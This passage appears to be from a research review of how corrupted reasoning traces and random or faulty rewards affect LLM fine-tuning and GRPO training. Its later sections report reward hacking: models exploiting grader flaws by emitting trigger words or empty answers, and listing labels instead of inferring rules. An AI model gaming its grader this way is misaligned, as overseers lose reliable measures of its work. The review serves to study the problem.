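Some corrupted training sets did more damage than the average one. The worst left the model with almost no right answers after SFT, 43.57 points below the model trained on clean traces. After GRPO, the lowest score among models that started from corrupted traces was 1.83 points below the clean baseline, or about 24 of the 1,319 test problems. The lowest of 360 runs would probably fall somewhat below the baseline by chance.

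Misra and colleagues also report that accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after GRPO. This adds little to the main result, because the scores after GRPO were so similar that SFT accuracy had hardly any variation to predict.

The paper's title says that reinforcement learning "unlearns" the corrupted reasoning, but the researchers did not check the models' steps after GRPO. Many steps probably improved, since wrong calculations on GSM8K rarely lead to the right number, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how many wrong steps remained.

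The design also makes recovery easier than it would be in repeated self-training. The planted traces were used only during SFT, and afterward the model learned from new attempts. In a loop like STaR, the corrupted model would generate the next training set.

### A wrong trace with the right answer

Of the three corrupted pairings, an answer filter would keep only a wrong trace with a right answer. This pairing harmed accuracy after SFT the least, a wrong trace with a wrong answer harmed it more, and a right trace with a wrong answer harmed it the most.

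The ranking makes sense because the score depends only on the final answer. Training on bad working with right answers still gives the model correct final answers to learn from, while training on sound working with wrong answers teaches it to reach a correct result and then give a different answer.

For the same reason, the ranking doesn't show that flawed-but-correct traces are harmless. A model that learns to write 31 and then answer 33 is giving an answer that its trace doesn't support, much like the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found. It can only do this reliably if it works out the answer some other way, and GRPO would then do little to correct the trace. The traces from these runs after GRPO would therefore be a better test of whether flaws remain than those from the other two pairings.

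These planted traces also differ from most traces that pass a filter in practice. The program carried the error through correctly to a wrong result and then replaced the answer, so the trace visibly contradicts its final answer, whereas in the baker's original solution a second error hides the first.

### Eight wrong sums

Misra and colleagues then removed nearly all the reasoning from the SFT examples. Each "form-only" example had a problem adding two numbers, a single line of working that gave the sum, and the same sum as the answer. In the corrupted version, the sum was a random number, as in 655 + 115 = 26.

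| Training before GRPO | Pass@2 after GRPO |
|---|---|
| No SFT | 35.00% |
| All clean GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| 8 correct sums | 60.93% |
| 8 wrong sums | 69.30% |

A model can't plausibly learn more arithmetic from wrong sums than from correct ones, so the gap between the last two rows is probably variation between runs. With other numbers of examples, from 16 to 256, correct and wrong sums gave similar results, and both beat the full set of clean solutions.

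The researchers conclude that SFT teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that works. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) had similarly reported that models did equally well after reinforcement learning whether their earlier training examples reached correct or incorrect solutions, as long as the examples contained useful habits such as backtracking.

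In the form-only experiment, though, "form" may mean little more than putting the answer in the right place. The scoring program accepted an answer only in an exact format after a particular marker, and the model trained without SFT formatted its solutions poorly. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1 percent, less than 10 points behind the others. It could evidently find most of the answers but rarely wrote them in the accepted format on the first or second attempt.

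Formatting does not explain why a few sums beat thousands of clean solutions, since both teach the format. Misra and colleagues suggest that longer training on detailed solutions narrows what the model tries during GRPO. The clean solutions may also have been a weak baseline, because people wrote them. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on competition mathematics and got up to 23 percent accuracy with solutions written by other models, against 17 to 19 percent with human-written ones. They argue that a model learns more easily from text closer to what it would write itself. Eight short sums would leave the model's own way of writing mostly unchanged.

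### Why random digits do so little damage

An experiment in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that models tolerate a great deal of false content. However, the paper uses "structure" to mean the logical order in which steps build on, check and revise one another, rather than the layout of the answer.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long reasoning traces with correct answers, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with damaged versions of the traces and averaged each model's scores over four mathematics tests.

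| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers instead | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

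The smaller differences are unreliable because two of the four tests are very short. Replacing right answers with wrong ones lowered the average score by 3.2 points, but 2.5 of those points come from just three problems on the 30-problem AIME. Breaking the traces' structure lowered scores by far too much to be explained by the short tests.

The sudden collapse between 70 and 100 percent randomized digits happens because the right digit remains the most common one until every digit is randomized. Suppose the right digit in some position is 8. If a program replaces 70 percent of digits with a random digit from 0 to 9, an 8 still appears 37 percent of the time, and every other digit appears 7 percent of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and writes the likeliest digit will write 8. When the program randomizes every digit, all ten are equally common, so the model can't learn which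 one is right.

Havrilla and Iyer found the same kind of threshold with a much smaller model in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024). The model learned addition perfectly from traces with 70 percent of the digits corrupted, but failed at 90 percent. If their program always changed a corrupted digit to a different one, 90 percent is the point where the right digit becomes no more common than any other.

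Havrilla and Iyer also compared two kinds of error. In the baker's solution, the first kind would be 6 × 8 = 46 followed by 48 − 15 = 33, where the next line uses the correct product. The second would be 6 × 8 = 46 followed by 46 − 15 = 31, where the mistake carries forward. Errors that carried forward did more damage, even at lower rates. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can ignore an isolated mistake and use earlier lines that are still correct, whereas a mistake that carries forward makes everything after it unreliable. This fits the finding by Misra and colleagues that errors in the first equation lowered accuracy after SFT more than errors in the last.

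A model's own mistakes are less likely to average out than random digits. A model that has learned that 6 × 8 is 46 will keep writing 46, so the training set will repeat the same wrong answer. Misra and colleagues' errors are closer to this, because a program that always swaps multiplication and division creates a pattern the model can learn. The one error type that inserted random numbers lowered accuracy more slowly than the others. But even the realistic errors came from a program that ignored which mistakes the model tended to make on that problem. The errors Zhang counted over five rounds of ordinary self-training came from the model itself, and they hardly declined.

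### False explanations for false answers

*Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024) found much more serious harm from false training data. Cho collected about 20,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice, on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each question, ChatGPT wrote a sound explanation of the right answer and a false explanation of a wrong one. Cho then fine-tuned two 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on mixtures of the sound and false explanations.

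| False examples in training | LLaMA 2, average of all tests | LLaMA 2, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 45.7% | 19.7% |

MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The model scored 19.7 percent, which suggests that it had learned to avoid the right option. When asked which planet humans live on, it chose the Sun and explained that the Sun provides heat and light to the Earth.

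Cho always paired false reasoning with a wrong answer, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An answer filter would have removed every false example. Cho's results are therefore a good argument for filtering by answer, but they provide little evidence about flawed traces that pass the filter.

Training on nothing but wrong answers did a lot of harm here and little in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but the two sets of wrong answers were very different. Li and colleagues used a strong model's failed attempts at difficult problems, which can contain many sound steps, so the model trained on them could still learn a useful method. Cho had ChatGPT argue for a wrong option chosen at random, often on an easy question, and from those arguments a model could learn mostly a habit of picking wrong options.

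At least on some tasks, models still do better after training on correct attempts than on incorrect ones when the attempts haven't been deliberately corrupted. Chandra and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Three small models scored 16 to 21 percent after training on another model's failed attempts and 34 to 38 percent after training on its successful ones.

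Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on clean examples. The model recovered most of its accuracy on most tests, but did not match a model trained only on clean data. Misra and colleagues' model recovered more fully with GRPO, possibly because GRPO, unlike SFT on clean examples, also penalizes wrong answers. But the models, tasks and amounts of training also differed, so a fair comparison would need to test both methods on the same corrupted model.

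### Irrelevant traces that still help

Testing whether invalid steps disappear when accuracy improves requires a task on which a program can check every step. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. A*, a standard search algorithm, solves such a maze by keeping a list of cells to explore. It repeatedly takes the most promising cell off the list, marks it as closed and adds its neighbours. The trace is a written record of these operations, and the answer is the path from start to goal.

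Their checking program replays the trace and rejects it if, for example, the trace enters a wall, closes a cell that was not on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives. One faulty operation is enough for rejection, even in a trace of thousands of tokens.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One group learned from correct traces. Another learned from "swapped" data, which paired each maze and its correct path with a trace from a different maze, so every example had a wrong trace and a right answer. A third group learned only the paths.

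For mazes without loops, the model trained on correct traces solved 79.9 percent of new mazes, the one trained on swapped traces 83.3 percent, and the one trained without traces 10.0 percent. For mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1 percent and the one trained on correct traces 56.2 percent. None of the traces produced by the models trained on swapped traces were valid. Repeating the random-wall experiment with a different random start, and again with a different shuffle of the traces, gave similar results.

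These models clearly benefited from traces that had nothing to do with the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues think the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. This could help explain the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues, whose model got worse when they replaced steps with ones from other traces. A swapped maze trace is still one coherent search, whereas a trace assembled from many solutions refers to cases and results that don't exist. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

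The benefit did not carry over to a larger model pretrained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops. On new mazes of the same kind, it solved 99.7 percent after training on paths alone and 98.0 percent after training on swapped traces. On mazes with longer corridors, it solved 99.3 percent after training on correct traces, 78.2 percent after paths alone, and 76.6 percent after swapped traces. The researchers call these results largely consistent with those from the small models, but here swapped traces did not improve accuracy, while correct ones did.

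### Rising accuracy with fewer valid traces

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the small models with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. The model first trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes became much more accurate, but its traces got worse. The table shows its results on new mazes of the same kind, with the middle rows calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Before GRPO | Checkpoint 70 | Checkpoint 140 |
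|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes solved | 56.2% | 82.4% | 89.1% |
| Solved with a valid trace | 45.6% | 53.8% | 38.7% |
| Solved with an invalid trace | 10.6% | 28.6% | 50.4% |
| Trace-error rate | 18.9% | 34.7% | 56.6% |

Flaws clearly compounded here during reinforcement learning while accuracy rose, although the model's training data contained no deliberately planted errors. A shift towards harder mazes cannot fully explain the compounding, because the model solved fewer mazes with a valid trace at the end than at the start.

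The result also counts against Wen and colleagues' theory. Averaged over five kinds of test maze, invalid traces led to a correct path only about 10 percent of the time before GRPO, while valid ones almost always did. Under the theory, GRPO should therefore have made invalid traces rarer. Instead, they rose from 60 to 67 percent of all traces, and by the end they led to a correct path about 53 percent of the time.

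The average seems to have hidden the spread of a flaw that still led to correct answers. Traces whose first error was closing a cell that was not on the list rose from 18 to 40 percent of all traces, while garbled traces became less common. This resembles the earlier mixture of poor guesses and a dependable shortcut, although some of these errors may be harmless slips in an otherwise sound search.

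This did not happen on the mazes without loops, where GRPO raised accuracy from 79.9 to 89.6 percent and the trace-error rate stayed between 2 and 3 percent. The starting error rate may also vary between runs. The paper reports that 58.9 percent of traces were valid before GRPO for a second model trained on random-wall mazes, compared with 81.1 percent for the first. But the 58.9 percent may be a share of all mazes rather than solved ones, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

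In a further experiment on mazes without loops, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces before SFT, then applied GRPO.

| Traces swapped | Mazes solved, before and after GRPO | Trace-error rate, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 15.1% → 8.1% |
| Half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 18.8% → 26.4% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 69.7% → 86.8% |

Accuracy rose in all three cases, most where the traces were worst. But flaws washed out when a quarter of the original traces were irrelevant and compounded when half or more were. The model may need many swapped examples before it can reliably solve a maze without a relevant trace. Once it can, rewarding only the path no longer favours valid searches.

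If the same pattern held in repeated self-training, a loop that began with few flawed traces would gradually lose them, while one that began with many would produce even more in each round. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test this, because they corrupted the data only once and then ran a single phase of GRPO.

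## Training with random or wrong rewards

In the maze experiments, accuracy rose while valid traces became rarer, but the reward still depended on getting the right path. Accuracy can also rise when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, and gave each solution a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when right answers were rewarded.

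A random reward can't select for sound reasoning. In the formula from Wen and colleagues, *a* and *b* become the chances that a valid and a flawed attempt earn a reward, and with a coin toss both are 50 percent. The expected scores are then zero, so training shouldn't push the model in any direction on average. If accuracy still rises by 20 points with random rewards, a similar rise in an ordinary run doesn't show that checking the answers improved the reasoning. The reasoning may have improved too, but showing that takes separate evidence.

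### Five rewards

Shao and colleagues compared five rewards over 300 training steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| A solution earns a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is right | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 attempts made before training | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
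| it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third row, the researchers took problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced largely correct reasoning.

Random rewards eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points even when each solution had only a 0.1 percent chance of a reward. With 16 attempts per problem, about 98 percent of these groups of attempts would contain no reward, so the model would learn nothing from them.

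The gains depended heavily on the model and the test. Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and some of these models got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, the right-answer reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### A switch to code that never runs

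Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. Its solutions were right 60.9 percent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 percent of the time when they didn't. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions containing code eventually reached 95.6 percent.

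The table shows how many of the 500 problems the model solved before training and after 150 steps, grouped by whether it used code. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and totals.

| Method before → after | Random reward | Right-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Words → code | 34 → 98 of 142 | 20 → 56 of 72 |
| Code → code | 164 → 155 of 268 | 105 → 119 of 165 |
| Code → words | 34 → 41 of 57 | 93 → 125 of 160 |
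| Words → words | 15 → 31 of 33 | 29 → 91 of 103 |
| All problems | 247 → 325 of 500 | 247 → 391 of 500 |

With random rewards, 64 of the 78 additional right answers came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. It solved nine fewer of the problems on which it used code both before and after training. Rewarding right answers improved results in all four groups, most of all on problems where the model used words both times.

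The model could get much of this improvement without training. When Shao and colleagues made it begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

Code cannot be the whole explanation, though, because rewarding the particular wrong answers only when the solution contained no Python still produced the full gain on MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never used code before or after training.

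Nobody counted invalid steps in these experiments, so the effect on the trace-error rate is unknown. The effect would also depend on whether a judge accepts a predicted program output as a calculation the model did internally or rejects it as a number the trace does not justify. If the judge rejects such outputs, the switch to code would look like a large increase in flawed reasoning.

### Clipping

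A random reward carries no information about correctness, so something else must determine how training changes the model. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Clipping stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved more than about 20 percent, in relative terms, from its value when the model wrote the solution.

Suppose a token starts with a probability of 50 percent. If random rewards push it above 60 percent, clipping blocks further upward pushes but allows downward ones, which tends to pull it back. If it falls below 40 percent, clipping blocks downward pushes and allows upward ones. For a token that starts at 85 percent, the upper limit would be 102 percent, so clipping never blocks upward pushes. It still blocks downward pushes if the probability falls far enough, so on average clipping raises the token's probability.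 Under this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already does most.

To test this, the researchers disabled clipping in three ways. Without clipping, neither code use nor accuracy rose reliably over 650 steps, although some runs reached high accuracy by chance. Shao and colleagues give clipping bias as the explanation in their February 2026 revision, whereas they had left the exact mechanism open in the first version.

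Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment several times with the same settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy could fall with clipping and often rose without it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation is weaker evidence against the clipping account than the repeated runs, which suggest that clipping is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. Random pushes largely cancel out over many updates, so a bias one seventeenth their size would match their accumulated effect after about 290 updates (17²) if it always pointed the same way.

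Chen and colleagues found that training with clipping made the model's outputs less varied, while training without it made them more varied. Accuracy could rise in either case. Less variety helps when a model's most common solutions are right, but may entrench its mistakes when those solutions are wrong.

### Problems the model had seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards help Qwen models recall answers from their training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent.

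This is strong evidence that the model had memorized much of the test. To test whether memorization explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance on these problems, while random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains. Rewarding only wrong solutions quickly ruined performance.

The comparison changed more than the model's familiarity with the problems. Calculating long expressions with decimal answers is a different task from MATH-500 and offers fewer alternative methods to switch to. The right-answer reward also gave partial credit for close answers, so it carried more information than a reward of 0 or 1.

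Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting accuracy was misleadingly low because the model did much worse when prompted in the standard chat format. Most of its apparent gain on MATH-500 only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Like the formatting gains discussed earlier, this recovery needs no change in reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples.

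*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the parts of the network that support this recall. However, it classified questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This classification assumes that leakage caused the gains, so the paper can't serve as independent evidence for that claim.

A model can recall an answer and still produce a trace without flaws. Many of Qwen's completions of the partial problems contained coherent reasoning, which the model may have memorized along with the answer. A judge would have no reason to reject such a trace, even though it is little evidence of whether the model could solve a new problem.

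### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's initial strength. If a model already gets most attempts right, a random reward will rarely go to a wrong answer. For a group of *G* attempts with *c* right answers, they calculate how much of the learning signal the right answers lose when random rewards replace true ones:

expected loss = *c*(*G* − *c*) / *G*

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if either 14 or 2 are right. The smaller loss when 14 are right may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve. In every case, the loss equals the entire signal that true rewards would have given, so on average random rewards do not favour right answers, however strong the model is.

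The experiments support the claim better than the formula does. A Llama model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training. Around step 150, the updates became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. The model also improved when trained with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

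These results show that the gains are not unique to Qwen. They don't rule out memorization, because the researchers report signs that the Llama model's base model and teacher had both seen MATH-500.

### The best run and the typical run

In *Spurious Rewards*, OLMo models barely responded to random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the response depends on how far an OLMo model is through its original training. The study tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the model could not have memorized.

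One experiment compared two versions of a model after training them on identical solutions with identical random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of general pretraining. The later one was also trained on 5 billion tokens of a more selective mixture of text before the experiment. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

| Version being trained | Who wrote the solutions | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
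|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Earlier version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the number of wrong solutions that happen to earn a reward can't fully explain the difference. The best run rose from 13.5 to 80 percent, but the average gain in that condition was under five points.

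Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens and did 32 training runs per condition. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best run. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Neither condition contained a problem to solve, so the instruction alone may have been enough to make the model practise a way of answering.

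The 68.5 percent is the highest of 32 results. A separate set of eight runs on real questions better shows what usually happens. These runs started from 13.5 percent and gained 26.8 points on average. Four reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, so the other four must have finished at an average of roughly 8 to 17 percent, about where they began. The version used in these runs also had the largest average gain of the twelve tested from that later stage of training. The twelve average gains ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three exceeded 10.

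Training with a random reward therefore seems more like a gamble than weak teaching. A researcher who picks the best run by its test accuracy is also selecting for right answers, even though the reward was not based on them. By contrast, when Mao and colleagues rewarded right answers, the version from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points on average, and its worst run still reached 61.5 percent.

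The spread between runs may also explain why Wu and colleagues saw no reliable gain on their own newly generated problems. If most runs fail and a few improve greatly, a small experiment can easily miss the successes. Memorization and a poor starting format probably account for a good part of the original 21.4-point gain, but they can't account for Mao and colleagues' best runs. No explanation so far predicts which runs will succeed.

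### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Most faulty graders do not err purely at random. *Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of grading errors and distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the solution is right, while the chance of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the solution, such as a keyword or the format of the answer.

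Random errors mostly slow learning, because nothing a model does can make them more likely. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered *J*, Rad and colleagues' measure of grader quality, to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without errors, though memorization may explain part of this result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30 percent of questions, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

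A systematic error can be much worse if the model can produce the feature that triggers it. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks, the damage followed the product of two quantities:

- how much more often a solution earns a reward when it has the feature
- how often the model already writes solutions with it.

When the grader wrongly accepted any solution containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. When it accepted any solution that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time gave the model too little advantage to exploit.

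Shao and colleagues had also rewarded solutions just for containing "python", and Qwen2.5-Math became more accurate. The effect of such a reward evidently depends on more than the word itself. When Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python, it usually also made a serious attempt at the problem, and the reported training lasted only 100 steps. In the arithmetic experiment, the model could presumably earn the reward without a serious attempt.

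Language models used as graders make errors of this kind. One accepted generic openings, and after training, 94 percent of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". Another accepted empty responses, and 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to blank outputs, which became dominant within about 170 steps.

### Majority votes over long runs

Some systems use the model's own most common answer as the answer key, which can work surprisingly well early in training. In one study, only 37 percent of the most common answers were right, but 92 percent of the individual rewards were. Suppose a model attempts the baker's problem 16 times, wrongly answers 31 in four attempts, and gives twelve different wrong answers in the rest. The answer key is then 31, which is wrong, but the twelve other attempts still correctly receive no reward.

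*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined where wrong rewards come from by sampling 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-3B. Very common answers were mostly right, and rare ones were mostly wrong. Answers of middling frequency were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they caused much of the wrong reward. If such an answer wins the vote, training makes it more common, which makes it look more trustworthy.

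The reward measures agreement, so a model can keep increasing it by agreeing with itself more often, whether or not it is right. *Checking the Checkers* collects several reports of what happens when training continues:

- On large training sets, one study found that every reward it tested that came from the model itself eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.
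- In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.
- In another, the accuracy of the model's attempts fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent as the training reward rose.

Short runs on small sets can give very different results. Majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 percent, although memorization probably affects that test too. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the majority labels came from the model before training and never changed, so the model couldn't increase its reward by moving the labels towards its own mistakes. The majority-vote condition in Zhang's experiment updated its labels but ran for only five rounds.

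Average accuracy can also hide the damage. In one study of self-generated rewards, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent. Their accuracy on a single attempt nevertheless stayed level or rose, presumably because they had become more consistent on the problems they could still solve.

In one study, supplying correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

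### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The errors that build up in majority-vote runs are wrong answers, as with SECToR. An answer key would reject them, so these runs are a poor guide to how fast flawed traces with correct answers would spread. The distinction between random and exploitable errors applies more directly to such traces.

The error in rewarding flawed but correct traces is usually systematic, because some flaws lead to the right answer much more often than others. As in the odds model, a dependable shortcut has an advantage that the model being trained can exploit, while lucky guesses and harmless slips do not.

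The size of that advantage depends on how well the model reasons without the shortcut. If valid attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, even a perfect shortcut is only 10 percentage points better. If they succeed 10 percent of the time, a shortcut that works in 60 percent of cases is 50 points better. Pressure towards shortcuts should therefore be strongest on problems the model can't yet solve properly, provided it sometimes finds the shortcut. Rising accuracy also looks most impressive on these problems.

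*Checking the Checkers* describes a set of experiments close to this situation. Models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the grader tested only whether their answer gave each example the right label. Models trained with reinforcement learning often listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74 percent of hard tasks. In one training run, the grader's reward and the quality of the rules began to diverge at about step 250.

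Researchers could see that drift because they had a stricter test of the rules. In ordinary mathematics training, the reward and the final test both check only the answer, so a shortcut that works equally well on both raises both scores. Comparing training reward with test accuracy is a common way to catch a model exploiting its grader, but it would miss this kind of shortcut.

Rewarding the steps as well could expose such shortcuts, but a judge that scores steps also makes errors that a model can exploit. When researchers trained a model on one such judge's scores, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased the model's solutions. The judge had been rewarding the wording of the steps as well as their validity.

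A common flaw could also spread without giving any advantage, as Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO suggested. Training with random rewards would test for this. If the trace-error rate rose as much with random rewards as with rewards based on an answer key, selecting traces by their answers could not be the main cause.
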